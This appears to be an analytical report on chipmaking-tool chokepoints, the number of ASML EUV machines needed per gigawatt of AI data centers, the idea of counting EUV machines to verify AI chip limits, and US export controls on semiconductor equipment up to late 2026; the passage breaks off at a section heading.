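If each layer in a 12-layer stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had a 95 percent chance of working, and one bad layer ruined the stack, only 54 percent of stacks would work. KLA reports that, for some of its products, HBM now needs nearly as much inspection as advanced logic. It expects $1.1 billion in revenue from inspecting and measuring advanced packages in 2026, over 70 percent more than in 2025.

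KLA's market share depends on how analysts define the market. Castellano gives it 73.8 percent of metrology and inspection in 2025, with Applied Materials second at 9.8 percent. Henry Fund (2026), from a student-run investment fund at the University of Iowa, gives it 60 percent of process control, the industry's name for this class of tools. The investor site Trefis gives 58 percent. Castellano and Trefis both put KLA's share at least about seven times higher than its nearest competitor's.

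The process control market more than doubled, from $6.0 billion in 2020 to $12.9 billion in 2025. Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) puts process control at 7.4 percent of wafer equipment spending in 2025, rising to about 9 percent by 2030. Those percentages more likely refer to KLA's own sales, because $12.9 billion would be nearly 11 percent of wafer equipment spending in 2025, and KLA's finance chief described a rise of about that size as an increase in the company's share of the equipment market.

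KLA's chief executive, Richard Wallace, told investors in July 2026 that newcomers struggle because a fab needs many different inspection machines but only a few of each, so a competitor has to develop a wide range of products that each sell in small numbers. KLA also has about 1,600 to 1,700 engineers who help customers work out which defects matter. Wallace was defending the company's position, but his explanation is convincing because inspection software improves with examples of real defects, and the most useful examples come from leading fabs, which already use KLA's machines.

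Even a willing supplier would need time to fill a gap in supply. Customers wait about a year for a typical KLA machine and up to two years for some models. Adding capacity to make the optical parts takes 12 to 24 months. Tokyo Electron delivers in three to four months.

### Writing and inspecting masks

Electron-beam writers draw the pattern on a mask. The older kind draws one small shape after another, so a mask with more shapes takes longer. A multi-beam writer splits the electrons into many beams and switches each one on or off as the mask moves beneath them, so writing time hardly depends on how intricate the pattern is. The first production model from IMS Nanofabrication of Austria used about 262,000 beams. Multi-beam writers help with EUV masks, which have very fine patterns, and with the curved shapes that designers increasingly use to correct for optical distortion.

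Intel acquired IMS in 2015, and TSMC later took a stake in it. IMS competes mainly with NuFlare of Japan. By Lin's figures, NuFlare and another Japanese firm, JEOL, account for 91 percent of electron-beam writing tools, but those figures include the older kind of tool. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market*, experts from 51 companies ranked mask writing as the top investment priority at the leading edge for 2026, closely followed by mask inspection and repair.

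A fab that could not get a multi-beam mask writer could still use masks made on older machines. One mask prints thousands of wafers, so a government that needed chips quickly might accept a slow mask writer much more readily than a slow scanner. The slow writer would mainly delay development, when engineers revise masks repeatedly.

EUV masks are harder to inspect. A bump 3.4 nanometers high under the mask's reflective coating shortens the path of reflected EUV light by 6.8 nanometers, about half a wavelength. That is enough to cancel some of the light around the bump and leave a dark spot on the wafer. The same bump shifts 193-nanometer DUV light by less than 4 percent of a wavelength. Todoroki and Miyai (2023), in *Actinic patterned mask inspection for EUV lithography*, explain that inspection with DUV light finds some of the defects that would print but misses these "phase" defects. Actinic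 inspection, which uses 13.5-nanometer light, finds them.

The Japanese company Lasertec introduced the first actinic inspection system for patterned EUV masks in 2019. It can also check a mask at high resolution through its pellicle (Gondaira, Todoroki and colleagues, 2024, *Actinic patterned mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography*). A fab therefore does not have to remove this protective membrane for each inspection. Lasertec (2025) announced a faster model for fabs in October 2025.

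Fortune (2024) said Lasertec had a near-monopoly in inspection systems for EUV. The sales summary for MarketPublishers' *Global EUV Mask Defect Inspection Equipment Market 2025* names two dominant suppliers, KLA and Lasertec, and puts Lasertec's delivery time at two years. The two sources probably differ because KLA's mask inspectors use DUV light or electrons rather than EUV light. A fab without Lasertec's machine could combine KLA's tools with test prints, checking the wafers for defects that repeat in every exposure. However, test prints take up valuable scanner time and reveal a flaw only after it has printed.

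Copying an actinic inspector requires building another EUV light source and set of EUV mirrors. The source can be much weaker than a scanner's, but the mirrors still have to form a sharp image.

### Bonding memory stacks

HBM makers use several kinds of bonder. A wafer thinned to a few tens of micrometers bends like paper, so a temporary bonder glues it to a stiff carrier, and a debonder separates them later. In one common method, a thermocompression bonder then stacks the dies by heating and pressing tiny solder bumps until they join. Hybrid bonding uses no solder and joins copper directly to copper. This makes the stack thinner and allows closer connections, but a single particle can hold two surfaces apart.

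Austria's EV Group had 83 percent of the market for wafer bonding and aligning tools in Lin's figures, and Germany's SUSS MicroTec had 13 percent. Tokyo Electron is now a serious competitor. China Electronics News reports that Tokyo Electron's wafer bonder is in large-scale production use for HBM, and Envalith puts expected sales of the company's bonders, debonders and related laser tools at about ¥500 billion over five years. The machines that stack individual dies come from other firms, including Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea, ASMPT of Singapore and Besi of the Netherlands.

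Bonding equipment is a weak chokepoint for any one government because so many companies in different countries make it. Demand can still exceed supply for a while because HBM makers are all expanding at once.

### Which tools are the strongest chokepoints

The table ranks the classes of tools from strongest to weakest chokepoint for a country that wants to mass-produce leading AI processors with EUV. Such a country needs every class in some form, so the ranking depends on how few firms sell each machine, what else could do the job and how hard the machine is to copy. The difficulty of copying is a matter of judgment, and neighboring rows could reasonably be swapped.

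| Class of tool | Main suppliers | Fallback | Difficulty of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actinic EUV mask inspection | Lasertec, near-monopoly | Other inspection methods and test prints | Very high |
| Wafer inspection and measurement | KLA, 58–74% | Applied Materials and smaller firms, for some tasks | Very high |
| ALD and epitaxy | ASM, over 55% of ALD; Applied Materials leads in epitaxy | Other US and Japanese makers | High |
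| Multi-beam mask writing | IMS and NuFlare | Slower single-beam writers | High |
| Resist tracks | Tokyo Electron, 91% overall and about 100% for EUV | Screen | Fairly high |
| Plasma etching | US firms 59%, Japanese firms 29% | Another large maker, after requalifying the step | High for the finest cuts |
| CVD and PVD | US firms, 78% and 86% | Japanese and newer Chinese makers | Moderate |
| Ion implantation | US firms | Smaller makers elsewhere | Moderate |
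| Bonding | EV Group, Tokyo Electron, Hanmi and others | Another maker | Moderate |
| Wet cleaning and polishing | Japanese firms in cleaning, US firms in polishing | Several other makers | Lower |

The market for EUV tracks is as concentrated as the market for EUV scanners, but tracks rank only fifth because Screen already makes a similar machine. Wafer inspection ranks higher, even though its leading supplier, KLA, has a smaller market share, because rivals can replace only some of KLA's tools. Lasertec's inspection tool comes closest to an EUV scanner across all the tests, although a fab could keep running without it at a lower yield.

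A country without EUV scanners has no use for an EUV mask inspection tool, so wafer inspection would be the strongest chokepoint on the list for that country. If it built its own scanner, it would also need to inspect the masks, and Lasertec's machine would become important.

Which governments have the most power also depends on the class of tool. Most PVD and wafer inspection machines come from the United States. If it alone stopped exporting etchers, customers could still use Tokyo Electron's machines for many steps. Japan has both leading track makers and Lasertec.

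## How many EUV machines AI chips need

Companies usually describe an AI data center by the electric power it draws. Each gigawatt powers a certain number of processors and memory chips, most of which need time on an EUV machine, so the number of machines limits how many gigawatts of AI data centers the world can equip in a year. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that three and a half EUV machines can print the chips for another gigawatt of data centers every year.

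### One gigawatt, step by step

The table shows the EUV machine time needed to make the accelerators for one gigawatt of data center capacity. A pass is one trip of a whole wafer through the machine to print one layer.

| Step | Processors | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per gigawatt, at 3 kilowatts each | 333,000 | 333,000 |
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | 96 (8 stacks of 12) |
| Dies needed | 667,000 | 32 million |
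| Usable dies per wafer | 48 | 350 |
| Wafers needed | 13,900 | 91,400 |
| EUV passes per wafer | 20 | 5 |
| EUV passes needed | 278,000 | 457,000 |
| Machines needed for a year | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Most of these inputs are round-number assumptions for a large accelerator of 2026. The 3 kilowatts include each accelerator's share of the cooling, the network and the ordinary processors around it. About 64 large processor dies fit on a wafer. The yield formula put the flawless share at 45 percent, but the assumed usable share is 75 percent because some flawed dies still work with their damaged parts switched off. For memory, the assumptions are 500 dies per wafer, with 70 percent ending up in a working stack.

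The last row uses Patel's figures for the machine, 75 wafers an hour for 90 percent of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 591,000 passes a year

The processors and memory together take about 1.2 EUV machines. Memory takes more EUV time than the processors because an accelerator needs so much of it, even though a DRAM wafer has only a quarter as many EUV layers as a processor wafer.

### Why Patel's figure is higher

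Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 lithography layers, 20 of them EUV, so the 3 nm wafers alone need 1.1 million EUV passes. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at roughly 2 million passes, which requires 3.4 EUV machines per gigawatt.

That total leaves 900,000 passes for everything else. If a 5 nm wafer needs about eleven passes, based on TSMC's mask counts, the DRAM wafers account for about 830,000, or just under five each. The five passes in the table come from this calculation, so the two estimates differ only in their wafer counts. Patel's estimate includes four times as many 3 nm wafers and almost twice as many DRAM wafers.

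Part of the gap arises because the table covers only accelerators, while a data center also needs ordinary processors, switches and network chips. Patel expects most of Nvidia's versions of these to be made on 3 nm by the end of 2026, and the ordinary processors also need DRAM. But to fill the whole gap, these other chips would have to use three times as much 3 nm silicon as the accelerators, which seems too much. Less favorable assumptions narrow the gap further. If only flawless dies were usable and each accelerator drew 2 kilowatts instead of 3, the accelerators would need about 34,000 wafers, leaving some 20,000 for the other chips.

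The 55,000 figure is possible, but it requires pessimistic assumptions at nearly every step. But SemiAnalysis tracks actual wafer orders, which may capture waste that an idealized calculation misses. The true requirement is probably between 1.2 and 3.5 machines. The lower figure is certainly too low because it leaves out chips that every data center needs.

### The assumptions that matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the accelerator-only estimate.

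| Change | Machines per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Each accelerator draws 2 kilowatts | 1.9 |
| DRAM needs eight EUV passes | 1.7 |
| Only flawless processor dies are usable | 1.6 |
| Memory stacks have 16 dies | 1.5 |
| Machines process 120 wafers an hour | 0.8 |
| Machines process 220 wafers an hour | 0.4 |

Machine speed has by far the widest range. ASML rates its current standard model at 220 wafers an hour, almost three times Patel's figure of 75, but a fab that doubles the dose of light gets only about 110 to 120. Many of the machines fabs use are also older and slower, and some machine time goes to test wafers. Patel's figure may be about right as an average for the whole fleet in 2026, but it looks too low for new machines. Patel acknowledged ignoring improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple. At 120 wafers an hour, Patel's 2 million passes would take 2.1 machines.

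The number of EUV layers in DRAM is the assumption most likely to push the requirement up. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in July 2026 that the newest DRAM generations use more EUV layers. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of that call, reports that memory makers accounted for 49 percent of ASML's system sales in the second quarter. ASML expected its system sales to memory makers to grow by more than 75 percent in 2026, compared with a little over 25 percent for advanced logic. A forecast of AI computing that counted only processor wafers would miss a large part of the demand for EUV.

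### ASML's output and plans

ASML reported 48 EUV systems and total sales of €32.7 billion for 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it planned to deliver at least 60 standard EUV machines that year, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July the plan was about 65, which Fouquet called an increase of more than 50 percent in remarks transcribed in *ASML Holding NV*. That would mean at most 43 standard machines in 2025, so the figure of 48 presumably includes High-NA machines as well.

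In its July results, ASML (2026) said it planned to increase its standard EUV capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, to about 110. It gave the same percentages for immersion DUV machines, starting from about 130 in 2026. When an analyst asked whether 85 and 110 EUV machines would meet demand, Fouquet said yes but added that customers were still revising their forecasts.

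Three months later, ASML instead expected its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30 percent, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, up from €9.3 billion in the second. ASML sold 113 new lithography systems that quarter, including both DUV and EUV. It expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the whole year.

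ASML profits when its machines seem scarce, and customers who fear a shortage may order more than they need, so orders for 2029 are weaker evidence of need than machines running in fabs. But ASML also has a reason not to exaggerate, because telling chipmakers they will not get all the machines they want encourages them to look for alternatives.

### The ceiling on new data centers

Because the machines last for many years, the whole fleet sets the limit and not only the year's deliveries:

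gigawatts per year = machines in use × share of their time spent on AI / machines per gigawatt

Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. The table starts from 275 at the end of 2025, adds ASML's planned output of standard machines and assumes that chipmakers retire none. The last two columns show what the fleet could support if it printed only AI chips, first at Patel's ratio and then at the lower ratio for faster machines.

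| End of year | Machines added | Fleet | Gigawatts a year at 3.5 machines each | Gigawatts a year at 2.1 machines each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 97 | 162 |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 121 | 202 |
| 2028 | 110 (under study) | 535 | 153 | 255 |

Phones, personal computers and other products also use chips made with EUV. If AI chips got half the machine time, every figure in the last two columns would halve. The effect on data centers comes later than the dates suggest, because a new machine takes many months to install and each wafer then spends months in the fab.

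Patel expected about 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week by then, which would take about a quarter of that capacity. Elon Musk has talked of 100 gigawatts a year. The machines could supply either of them, but not both along with Anthropic, Google and everyone else at a similar scale while still making chips for phones.

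Patel's forecast of ASML's growth already looks too cautious. The forecast was for 80 machines in 2027 and, even with very aggressive expansion, only a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. Within months of the interview, ASML was studying an output of 110 machines for 2028. If output then stayed at 110 a year, the fleet would reach 755 by the end of 2030.

When Patel spoke, memory, processor wafers and fabs were scarcer than EUV machines, and Patel expected the machines to become the bottleneck only in 2028 or 2029. A fab takes two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has built a data center in eight months, and an EUV machine can't be used until there is a fab to house it. ASML's October announcement suggests that the shortage of EUV machines may arrive a year or so earlier than Patel expected. Even then, the machines may not be the main limit on AI chips in 2027, because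 a chipmaker short of them may also be short of finished fabs.

### Why ASML cannot expand faster

Money is not the main obstacle. In Patel's example, the three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion and the data center about $50 billion. Doubling the price of the machines would barely change the cost of a gigawatt, especially since they keep working for years afterward.

Optics are harder to speed up. Patel estimates that Zeiss makes hundreds of the mirrors a year, or around a thousand, too few for ordinary mass production. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion DUV machines than customers turned out to want. As a result, ASML started 2026 with low output of these machines, its finance chief Roger Dassen said on the July call, and had to make up for it in the second half of the year. Correcting a wrong forecast takes months even for DUV lenses, which Zeiss has made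 for decades, and is unlikely to be faster for EUV mirrors.

Trained people are also scarce. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on these optics, all of them highly specialized. ASML needs experienced workers at its customers' fabs too. It assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the fab, and then rebuilds and tests it there. Faster assembly would not help much if there were too few people to install the machines.

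Fouquet said that ASML could reach both 30 percent increases by making better use of its existing cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where it assembles the machines. Larger increases may well require new cleanrooms. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8, 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), but a site started then is unlikely to add much capacity before 2028.

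Suppliers are also slow to believe forecasts of demand. According to Patel, each company in the supply chain plans for a little less growth than its customer asks for, because suppliers remember earlier booms that ended badly. As a result, a maker of mirror parts plans for much less growth than AI companies forecast. Long-term contracts may be fixing this. ASML's customers now have such agreements with their own customers, and by mid-2026 ASML had taken a large number of orders for 2028.

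### Getting more from the machines already installed

Making 300 machines 10 percent faster adds as much capacity as 30 new machines, almost half of ASML's output of standard EUV machines in 2026. Many such upgrades are mostly software, so a fab gets the gain at once and loses little production time, Dassen said in an interview published with ASML's July results (ASML, 2026). Customers were taking whatever raised their output. Revenue from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter, more than ASML had forecast.

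New machines are also getting faster. Dassen told investors that ASML's planned 30 percent increase in EUV machines for 2027 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity, because the company will have stopped selling its slower model. The 1,000-watt light source planned for 2030 could add more. If half of a 340-machine fleet received it and each upgraded machine's output rose by half, the gain would equal 85 machines, or all of ASML's planned standard EUV output for 2027. Counting machines without accounting for their speed will understate the production ceiling by more each year.

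Patel thinks chipmakers can no longer shift much capacity from phones and computers to AI, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. The podcast's host suggested going back to 7 nm chips, which fabs can make without EUV. Patel thought this might happen if demand became desperate enough, but he expected the performance loss to be larger than a comparison of raw speed implies. Large models run on many chips at once (the Chinese company DeepSeek served one on 160), and data moves at least ten times faster within a chip than between chips. A model running on less capable chips would need more of them and would lose more time moving data between them.

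Better design can increase computing power without more EUV capacity. Patel estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips did about 20 times as much work as its earlier Hopper chips when serving some models at high speed, although both come from the same process generation. Most of the gain came from moving data faster between chips. EUV capacity therefore limits how many gigawatts of AI chips can be made, but the computing power that each gigawatt delivers keeps rising.

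### Counting machines to govern AI

One proposal for governing AI is to use this small stock of machines to verify an international agreement limiting AI chip production. Each government would declare its EUV machines, and inspectors would check the declarations against ASML's delivery records. Inspectors would also count the wafer passes recorded in the machines' logs, divide by the number of EUV layers per wafer, and compare the resulting number of wafers with the chips that the fab reported making. If the machines had printed many more wafers than the reported chips required, the fab would have to explain what happened to the rest.

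EUV machines are much easier to count than chips. At Patel's ratio, one machine corresponds to about 95,000 accelerators a year. A smuggler can hide an accelerator in a suitcase, but an EUV machine travels in many planeloads and needs specialists to assemble it. Only one company sells them, so there is only one set of records to check. Because new machines take so long to affect the supply of chips, an agreement to slow deliveries would give governments several years' notice of how fast computing could grow.

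However, inspectors can learn little about what machines print by counting them, because the same scanner can make phone chips one week and AI processors the next. With 340 machines in use, diverting 1 percent of their time would free the equivalent of 3.4 machines, enough for about a gigawatt of AI chips a year. Inspectors could not detect a diversion that small by counting machines, and probably not by counting wafers either, given how uncertain the conversion to gigawatts is. They would need to see which masks the fab used and what it shipped. Chipmakers guard that information closely, and TSMC or Samsung would have good reason to fear that an inspector might pass it to a competitor.

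Stopping every EUV machine would also not affect the accelerators already in data centers. An agreement meant to limit what AI developers do next year would have to cover those chips, and scanner records could at best help check how many there should be. Slowing deliveries has a similar weakness. Even if ASML shipped nothing after 2026, the 340 machines already in fabs could still print chips for up to 97 gigawatts every year at Patel's ratio.

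The count would also miss chips that fabs make with DUV alone, or with a scanner that a country builds for itself. Patel thinks China will have working EUV machines by 2030, though not many. A government that wanted to escape the limit would have a strong reason to build up this uncounted capacity. Counting immersion DUV machines too would close part of this gap, but ASML alone ships about 130 a year, and most of what they print is unrelated to AI.

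The hardest objection to an agreement based on EUV may be political. The machines are mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and export controls keep them out of China. Nearly all the inspections would therefore take place outside China, and China would remain the weaker party. China might accept that in return for limits on its rivals, but it would more likely ask for access to the machines, which the governments that control their export have refused for years.

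## How US export rules reach chipmaking machines

A company that builds a chipmaking machine in Malaysia can need an American license to ship it to a fab in China, even if the machine never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, claims authority over many foreign machines because they contain or were made with American parts, software or technology. Whether a sale needs a license depends on the machine's origin and type, the buyer, what the buyer will make, and whether any Americans help.

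Suppose a Malaysian company builds a $10 million epitaxy machine, which grows crystal layers on wafers. American parts under export controls account for $1.5 million of the price. A Chinese fab that makes 7 nm processors orders the machine.

### When US law applies to a foreign machine

American-made goods stay under US export rules wherever they go, so a fab in Singapore has to check those rules before it resells a used Californian etcher to China. A foreign-made machine also comes under the rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 percent for goods going to China. An epitaxy machine with 15 percent of its value in such parts falls below that threshold.

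If US content were the only test, a toolmaker could escape US law by changing suppliers. After the first big round of controls in 2022, many companies warned that the rules encouraged foreign firms to "design out" American products (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023).

The foreign direct product rule blocks most of this escape route. Under it, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the rule to many chipmaking tools. A machine now qualifies if its maker used certain American technology, if it came from a plant whose major equipment derives from such technology, or if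 it contains something from such a plant.

In practice, the chips inside the machine usually determine whether US law covers it. The epitaxy machine's controller contains chips that a foundry in Taiwan made partly with American etching and deposition tools, which is enough to bring the whole $10 million machine under US law. BIS presumes that at least one American tool helped to make any given chip, and it counts packaging and testing as part of making it. A seller whose machine contains even one chip, as nearly all modern machines do, therefore has to determine whether the rules apply before shipping.

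Sellers in certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, do not need a US license for the most tightly controlled tools if this rule is the only reason US law covers those tools. The exemption also applies in any country with equivalent controls. It does not apply to a seller whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. Malaysia is not on the exempt list. If the Malaysian company were Japanese and shipped from Japan, Japan's export rules would determine whether it could make the shipment.

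### The type of machine and the name of the buyer

The Commerce Control List describes controlled goods by what they can do. It includes epitaxy machines good enough for advanced chips, and sellers need a license to send one to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. This control is countrywide, so sellers need a license whether the buyer makes AI processors or chips for washing machines. The buyer's products do affect whether BIS grants the license, and for a Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, BIS starts from a presumption of denial.

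The seller also has to check whether the buyer is on the Entity List, which names organizations that cannot receive controlled goods without a license. BIS added 140 names on December 2, 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS marked nine of them and seven existing entries with "footnote 5". For these 16, the foreign direct product rule covers a much wider range of machines, including kinds that fabs use to make older chips.

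If the Chinese fab has a footnote 5 designation, the Malaysian company may need a license even for a simple tool that it could sell freely to a neighboring fab without that designation. Selling through a distributor would not avoid the requirement, because the rule applies if a footnote 5 firm has any part in the transaction, or if the seller has reason to know that a component will end up in equipment the firm has ordered.

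### What the buyer will make, and who helps

An end-use control depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans. If a seller knows that its goods will help make chips at a Chinese facility that produces advanced chips, it needs a license for any item subject to US export rules, including pumps and spare valves. The Malaysian company knows that its customer makes 7 nm processors, so this control also applies to its sale.

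BIS normally treats each building as a separate facility, so a company can buy tools for an older fab while running an advanced one nearby. If the two buildings are connected so that wafers can pass between them, the seller has to assume that both make advanced chips unless it can show otherwise. A related control covers listed goods that would help Chinese companies develop or build their own chipmaking tools, so a component maker has to ask about its customers' products too.

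US rules can restrict Americans from working on a machine even when the machine itself is entirely outside US law. "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and American companies, need a license to support advanced chip production in China, for example by installing or repairing a machine. One company told BIS that no allied government had imposed a comparable requirement on its own citizens. In 2023 BIS made it easier for Americans to work for toolmakers based in the United States or closely allied countries. An American engineer employed by the Malaysian company would still need a license to install the epitaxy machine.

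The order therefore needs a US license for two separate reasons, the type of machine and what the fab makes. The Malaysian company could apply but should expect a refusal.

### Three rounds of controls

In October 2022 BIS created the end-use controls, restricted US persons and put a short list of tools under a countrywide control for China. Most of the tools deposit metals such as cobalt and tungsten. BIS drew the line for advanced chips at three places:

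- processors and other logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with FinFET or gate-all-around transistors;
- NAND flash, the memory used for storage, with at least 128 layers;
- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less.

BIS had difficulty describing tools precisely enough. One item on its 2022 list covered machines that fill tiny gaps with cobalt or tungsten and leave no void wider than 3 nm. A commenter pointed out that fabs had used such tungsten machines for more than two decades, at nodes of 90 nm and larger. BIS rewrote the description in October 2023.

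The October 2023 rule also added more tools, including some for epitaxy, etching, annealing (brief heating), cleaning and DUV lithography. It extended the countrywide controls to Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes. For some of the less advanced DUV scanners, it cut the minimum American content that brings a machine under US law from 25 percent to zero, so a single controlled American part could be enough. The zero threshold does not apply to scanners from countries that also control them. BIS added the new items before the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group in which the United States and its allies coordinate such lists, had agreed to them, arguing that the security risk was too urgent to wait.

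By late 2024 BIS had found that Chinese firms of concern were still buying foreign tools that depended on American technology. It responded in the December rule with the new foreign direct product rules and a longer list of controlled tools. BIS put tools used only for advanced chips under countrywide control, and tools that older fabs also use under narrower controls that depend more on the buyer and the end use. The table shows some of the additions.

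| Kind of tool | Added under countrywide control | Added under narrower controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching for memory | Holes for the vertical wires in HBM, at least 10 times as deep as they are wide, cut at over 7 micrometers a minute | Holes for DRAM capacitors, over 30 times as deep as they are wide and under 40 nm across |
| Deposition of DRAM insulators | Into features over 200 times as deep as they are wide | Into features over 50 times as deep as they are wide |
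| Nanoimprint lithography | Overlay error under 1.5 nm | Overlay error of 1.5 to 4 nm |
| Cleaning | One wafer at a time, dried with carbon dioxide | None |
| Wafer inspection | None | Detects defects of 21 nm or less |
| Overlay measurement | None | Accurate to better than 0.5 nm and built into a resist track |

The division also loosened some controls. BIS moved seven kinds of tools from the countrywide list to the narrower one because older fabs commonly use them. These included the less advanced DUV scanners it had added a year earlier. At the same time, it put narrower controls on what a fab needs to print finer patterns with such a scanner: better overlay measurement, dense hard masks, software that splits a layer among several exposures, and upgrades that make a DUV machine more productive.

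BIS also changed how it defines advanced DRAM. Under the old limit, a manufacturer could keep its half-pitch just above 18 nm and still fit more memory on a chip by using a more compact cell or stacking dies. The December 2024 rule instead counted DRAM as advanced if each memory cell took up less than 0.0019 square micrometers or if the chip held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. With F at the old limit of 18 nm, the usual 6F² DRAM cell has an area of

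6 × (18 nm)² = 1,944 nm² ≈ 0.0019 μm²

For ordinary DRAM, the new limit is therefore almost the same as the old one. The newer 4F² cell, however, has an area of 0.0016 square micrometers at a half-pitch of 20 nm, and the new definition includes it where the old one would not have. BIS amended parts of the December rule again in January 2025.

BIS also placed export controls on HBM itself in December 2024. The controls cover stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which included every stack in production at the time. BIS noted that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM. Together with the new DRAM definition and the controls on the etching tools in the table, this made it harder for China to buy or make the memory.

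### Firms owned by listed firms

The Entity List names individual companies, and a legally separate subsidiary does not automatically share its parent's restrictions. A listed chipmaker could therefore set up a new company and order machines through it. Since December 2024, BIS has told sellers to be suspicious if a new customer shares managers or lead engineers with a listed firm, or if the customer orders something designed for a listed firm. But sellers have to notice the connection and judge how much it matters.

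The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 replaced this judgment with an ownership threshold. If listed firms together own at least half of a company, it falls under the same restrictions. A fab owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another would therefore be restricted. Sellers would need to trace ownership through holding companies and investment funds, which can be hard in China, but a listed firm could no longer avoid the restrictions just by registering a new subsidiary.

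The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year, starting November 10, 2025. Just before that year ended, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. The rule will take effect again after that date unless the bureau extends the suspension again.

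Beijing responded by suspending its own export controls on 16 American organizations for the same length of time, two more months from November 10, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), which attributes the decision to the latest round of trade talks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the American extension to the truce. The Affiliates Rule has become something to bargain with, so what happens to it in January probably depends more on trade negotiations than on how well it would work.

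The rule was short-lived, but it had effects outside the two countries. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that American pressure connected to the rule contributed to the Dutch government's decision to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

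### What BIS changed in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued several chip rules in 2026 but left its lists of controlled chipmaking tools largely unchanged. Around the middle of the year, the ChinaTalk newsletter's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted that the tool controls had received no substantive update since December 2024. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

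The largest rule of the year took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists its main changes, which concern data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, exports of AI chips to five more countries, and checks by foundries. None of them adds a type of chipmaking tool to the controls. In 2026, the United States thus changed who may buy or rent advanced chips but hardly changed who may buy the machines that make them.

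The end-use controls also apply to parts made in China for foreign machines, so BIS gave toolmakers in the United States and allied countries a temporary general license to keep using Chinese suppliers while they looked for others. The December 2024 rule extended this license to the end of 2026.

### Foreign-owned fabs in China

The end-use controls depend on where a fab is, not who owns it, so they also apply to fabs that South Korean and Taiwanese companies run in China. Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. TSMC makes 16 nm and older chips in Nanjing. All three companies used to have "validated end-user" status, a standing authorization to import American equipment without a license for each shipment.

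The United States withdrew this status from both Korean companies in 2025 and put them on annual licenses from 2026 (권 2026, *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*). TSMC's Nanjing fab went through the same change. BIS said in 2025 that it intended to approve what the fabs needed to keep running, but not expansions or technology upgrades.

That distinction is hard to maintain in a memory fab. An expert quoted by 권 says that the Korean fabs in China do not make the most advanced products but have to keep upgrading their equipment to cut costs. Refusing every upgrade would slowly make the fabs uncompetitive, while approving upgrades would improve memory production in China. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that both companies were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. They may be buying equipment while they still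 can, since neither had its license for 2027 by early December.

The dispute over Dalian shows how a delayed export license can put investment in the United States at risk. SK Hynix's American subsidiary Solidigm considered spending $45 billion on two NAND fabs in New York State and hoped to finance them by expanding in Dalian. In November, Wang (2026) reported in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* that Washington was withholding approval for the American tools Dalian needed. According to 권, Reuters reported on December 4 that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan because of the delay. The company says only that it is considering various options and has not chosen one.

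Annual licenses give Washington more control than the standing authorizations did, since it can reconsider each year what these fabs may install. But they suit the industry badly, because a company planning a fab several years ahead cannot know whether it will be allowed to equip it.

### Countrywide or end-use controls

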